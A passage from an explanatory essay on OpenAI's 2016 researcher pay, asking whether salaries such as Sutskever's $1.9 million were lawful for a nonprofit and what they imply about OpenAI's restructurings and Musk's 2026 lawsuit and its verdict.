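Other journalists have covered OpenAI's pay or its nonprofit status without using the article. Carson and Metz (2024), in *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows*, took Altman's 2023 pay from a later tax return. (This is Rachel Metz of Bloomberg, not Cade Metz.) Beaty (2024), in the Associated Press article *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, consulted specialists in nonprofit law. Their questions were about how OpenAI could become a for-profit, whether it still served its mission and whether its directors had conflicts of interest. The only pay at issue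 was equity that Altman might receive.

### Was OpenAI a company in charitable form?

US law doesn't require charities to pay much less than companies do, and the available evidence suggests that Sutskever's $1.9 million was not more than his work was worth. So the figure doesn't prove that OpenAI was a company all along, with a charity's tax status.

The law limits what a charity can pay insiders in two main ways. The rule against private inurement bans distributing profits to them but allows reasonable pay for real work. Under Section 4958, influential insiders who receive more than their work is worth owe a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't pay the excess back in time.

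Neither rule sets a maximum salary. Under the Treasury's regulations, reasonable compensation is what similar organisations, including taxpaying companies, would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. This makes sense because charities often compete with companies for staff. A nonprofit hospital, for example, would struggle to hire surgeons who could work at a for-profit one if it could only match what other charities pay.

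Siviq's comparison of OpenAI with other nonprofits is therefore a poor guide to whether the pay was legal. Pay at Google and Facebook is much more relevant. If Google offered Sutskever $6 million a year, the $1.9 million OpenAI paid him looks clearly reasonable.

A critic could reply that a laboratory with 52 employees is not "similar" to Google. That objection would be strong for a chief executive, since running a larger organisation is a different job, but it is weaker for a researcher who would do much the same work at either place. The regulations also let a charity use written offers from competing employers as evidence, though Brockman's second-hand list of offers would not be ideal.

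If a charity's board members without a conflict of interest approve pay in advance, rely on data about comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time, the IRS presumes the pay is reasonable unless it can show otherwise. OpenAI reported in the *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* of its 2018 return that "a committee of disinterested Board members using comparability data" decided the pay of its top managers, officers and key employees.

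This statement is weak evidence about Sutskever's $1.9 million. It comes from a return for a year in which nobody OpenAI listed received more than $541,667. OpenAI also did not include the data or name the committee's members. The wording closely follows a question on Form 990, so many charities give a similar answer. The founders' emails are more informative about 2016. They show that Brockman collected rivals' pay figures and took them to Musk and Altman, neither of whom drew a salary from OpenAI. That resembles the process the regulations describe, but the emails contain no formal board decision on Sutskever's pay.

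Section 4958 may not have applied to some of the 2016 pay. The regulations exempt fixed payments under a person's first contract with a charity, provided the person had no substantial influence over the charity beforehand. Goodfellow came from Google after OpenAI launched, so his $600,000 bonus was probably exempt if the contract specified the amount. Sutskever's case is less clear because he was a founder, which the regulations treat as a sign of influence.

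In December 2017, Congress created a separate tax on high pay at nonprofits, section 4960 of the tax code, starting with tax years that began after 2017. The employer pays 21% of whatever a covered employee receives above $1 million. Had the tax applied to Sutskever's 2016 pay, it would have cost OpenAI about $189,000.

The pay figures don't support a link between this tax and the later fall in Sutskever's pay. He already earned less than $1 million in 2017, before the tax applied. When his pay fell from $748,908 to $175,000 in 2018, OpenAI would have owed no section 4960 tax on either amount.

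The 2016 pay was therefore probably lawful. People can still believe that charity staff should earn less than company staff, but by that standard many nonprofit hospitals and universities also pay too much. Pay is also a poor test of whether OpenAI was really a charity or a company, since that test would imply that it became much more charitable between 2016 and 2023, when it was turning into one of the world's most valuable startups.

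### Did researchers take less for the mission?

The same $1.9 million can count in OpenAI's favour. If Sutskever could have earned several times as much at Google, the difference shows how much he gave up for OpenAI's mission. This argument holds only if the rival offers were real and the mission was the main reason he and others refused them.

Early readers disagreed about what the pay implied. In the LessWrong thread *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million*, someone quoted Metz's caveat about the lack of stock options and said that, if anything, they would expect OpenAI to raise base salaries to compensate. High cash pay would then be a substitute for stock, as Goodfellow's signing bonus seems to have been.

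Brown suggested in Inverse that the researchers could probably earn more elsewhere, but he took Zaremba's "borderline crazy" remark, one of the best pieces of evidence for this, to mean the opposite. Sutskever apparently gave up a lot to work at OpenAI, while Schulman gave up little or nothing in cash.

It is harder to show that the mission was the reason. A researcher might also have wanted to work with Sutskever, publish freely or help start a new laboratory. One Google employee told WIRED in 2016 he was willing to leave for OpenAI partly because of the strength of the group, but "to a very large extent" because of its mission. His statement is useful evidence, though people about to join an organisation have reasons to speak well of its purpose.

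People who join ordinary startups also accept lower salaries, usually in return for shares. This explains the lower pay of OpenAI's 2016 recruits less well because OpenAI had no shares to offer, although some recruits could get stock in Y Combinator's startups. Sutskever's later equity in OpenAI doesn't change what he gave up in 2016, because he could not have known then that a for-profit company would exist three years later or what a stake in it would be worth.

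### Could donations pay for it?

A third argument is that the pay explains why OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019. On this view, donors could not support such expensive staff, so OpenAI needed investors, and it also needed equity to offer its researchers.

OpenAI's accounts give only limited support to the first half of this argument. Its staff costs from 2016 to 2018 totaled about $38 million. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) puts the total that OpenAI raised from donors as a nonprofit at $130.5 million. One donor's $20 million contribution, pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018, was larger than OpenAI's staff costs for 2018. OpenAI was sometimes short of cash, as Altman's 2016 loan shows, but donors could have paid for salaries at the 2018 level for several years.

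Computing power was a much bigger problem than pay. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about half of what it spent on staff, but it expected to need far more. According to The Verge, Shivon Zilis, who later joined OpenAI's board, told Musk that its leaders wanted to raise $100 million "out of the gate" because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. That sum was more than six times the 2018 staff bill. By August 2017 the founders were discussing a funding round of $200 million to $1 billion.

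OpenAI gave pay as one of its reasons for creating the capped-profit company when it announced the change in March 2019. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, AI supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people", and that the new company could "attract employees with startup-like equity". Altman had suggested something similar, "startup-like compensation", to Musk in 2015.

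The argument is stronger when it rests on rivals' pay rather than OpenAI's own. Paying just ten researchers the $6 million that Google reportedly offered would have cost $60 million a year, about four times what OpenAI spent on all its staff in 2018. Google could pay much of that in stock, but a charity would have needed cash. By offering equity, OpenAI could promise researchers a share of future gains without first raising the money from donors.

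The 2016 pay figures are a reasonable clue to why OpenAI wanted equity, but they don't show that salaries forced it to change. With modest salaries and the same computing plans, OpenAI would still have needed investors.

### The 2025 restructuring and "Not for Private Gain"

Under the capped-profit structure, any returns above the cap were to go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have given up control and received shares.

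Hedley and colleagues wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to oppose this plan. The signatories include former OpenAI staff, law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The "private gain" in the letter's title comes from the statement in OpenAI's articles of incorporation that it does not exist for "the private gain of any person". The signatories do not complain about salaries, although the phrase could easily suggest that they do, and they cite OpenAI's tax returns only for the grants it made.

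The signatories' argument is about control and profit. They say the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty, enforceable by the attorneys general, to put humanity's interests first. Under the proposal, OpenAI's technology would pass to a company whose directors had to consider shareholders' financial interests, and the caps on profit might disappear. The signatories argue that no sale price could make up for this, because the money would not buy the nonprofit the same influence over a leading AI company.

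In its defence, OpenAI said in an April 2025 court filing that its structure made it harder to attract skilled staff, because every significant competitor could offer conventional equity. In the letter, Hedley and colleagues answer that OpenAI had accepted competitive disadvantages by design, and that hiring good people advances its charitable purpose "at best indirectly". Their answer would apply to the 2016 salaries too, with the important difference that OpenAI could pay Sutskever $1.9 million without giving up any control.

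In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, and that October it completed a revised restructuring with the approval of both attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The 2016 sums now look ordinary beside OpenAI employees' stock awards. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that employees receive an average of $1.5 million in stock awards a year. That is almost 80% of what OpenAI's best-paid researcher received in 2016, including a signing bonus.

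### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He claimed that he had given money to a charity and that its leaders had turned it into a business for their own benefit. "It is not okay to steal a charity," he testified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). Shortly before the trial, he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

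This argument is serious because donors give to a charity on the understanding that nobody will own the results. If its leaders can move the valuable work into a company and take stakes in it, that understanding is worth little, even if their salaries are reasonable.

OpenAI denied misusing Musk's $38 million in donations, saying the money had been "spent exactly as intended and in service of the mission", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

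OpenAI spent roughly $38 million on staff from 2016 to 2018, coincidentally about as much as Musk donated. OpenAI had other donors and other costs, so his donations didn't necessarily pay all the salaries. But much of the donors' money was meant for hiring researchers, and Musk knew this. "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me," he wrote in February 2016, in reply to Brockman's pay scale.

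Musk would therefore have been in a poor position to complain about high salaries, but his approval of them is not a good answer to the claim he actually made. A donor can want a charity to pay its researchers well and still object when they come to own part of a company that grew out of it. OpenAI has a more relevant reply in its account of the founders' negotiations, where it says Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit company. Even that would not show that he accepted the structure OpenAI later chose.

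### Why equity is different from salary

The trial also brought out the value of two founders' stakes in OpenAI. Sutskever's was worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion.

These stakes were worth far more than the pay in the tax returns. Sutskever's taxable pay from OpenAI and its related organisations came to about $4.4 million from 2016 to 2024, and his stake was worth about 1,600 times as much. Brockman's pay came to about $1.2 million. Although Sutskever received almost four times as much pay as Brockman, Brockman gained more overall because his stake was worth more than four times as much as Sutskever's.

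Salary and equity differ in kind as well as size. A salary pays for work, so once OpenAI had paid Sutskever his $1.9 million, he had no further claim on whatever his research might be worth. Equity is a claim on that value, and every share that goes to a founder or an investor leaves less for the charity.

Equity also gives its owner a financial interest in how the organisation changes. A director with a stake might gain billions if the board lifts a cap on profits, while one on a fixed salary would gain nothing directly. OpenAI recognised this problem in 2019, when it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes and barred those directors from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts to investors and employees.

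Andrew Steinberg, the nonprofit lawyer, told Beaty that regulators often defer to a board's judgement as long as its members don't stand to gain from the transaction. Musk and Altman did not stand to gain from the 2016 salaries. The founders' equity is harder to defend on this ground, because Sutskever and Brockman both sat on the nonprofit's board for several years after 2019.

None of this proves that the equity was improper. A charity may own a for-profit company, and the company may give its staff a share of the gains. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, nobody knew whether the stakes would ever be worth anything, and a grant that was reasonable when it was made can still make someone extremely rich. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI's leaders should have been able to hold a financial stake in its success at all. Metz's figures are not evidence on that question because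 they are from 2016, when OpenAI had no equity to own.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims, finding that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

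The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had argued any harm to Musk took place before 2021, which would have put it outside the three-year limit. One of the released emails shows that Musk knew about the for-profit company by March 2019, when he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. A claim about the 2016 salaries would have missed the limit by even more, since Musk had discussed them as OpenAI was setting them.

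Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to DW.

It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal. The Decoder's headline uses the word "appeals", but its article reports only that he announced one. A later story, The Next Web's *‘Scam Altman’*, also reports only that he said he would appeal. Musk's AI company, xAI, has an appeal against OpenAI at the Ninth Circuit, but it is from a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching its engineers to get its trade secrets (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).
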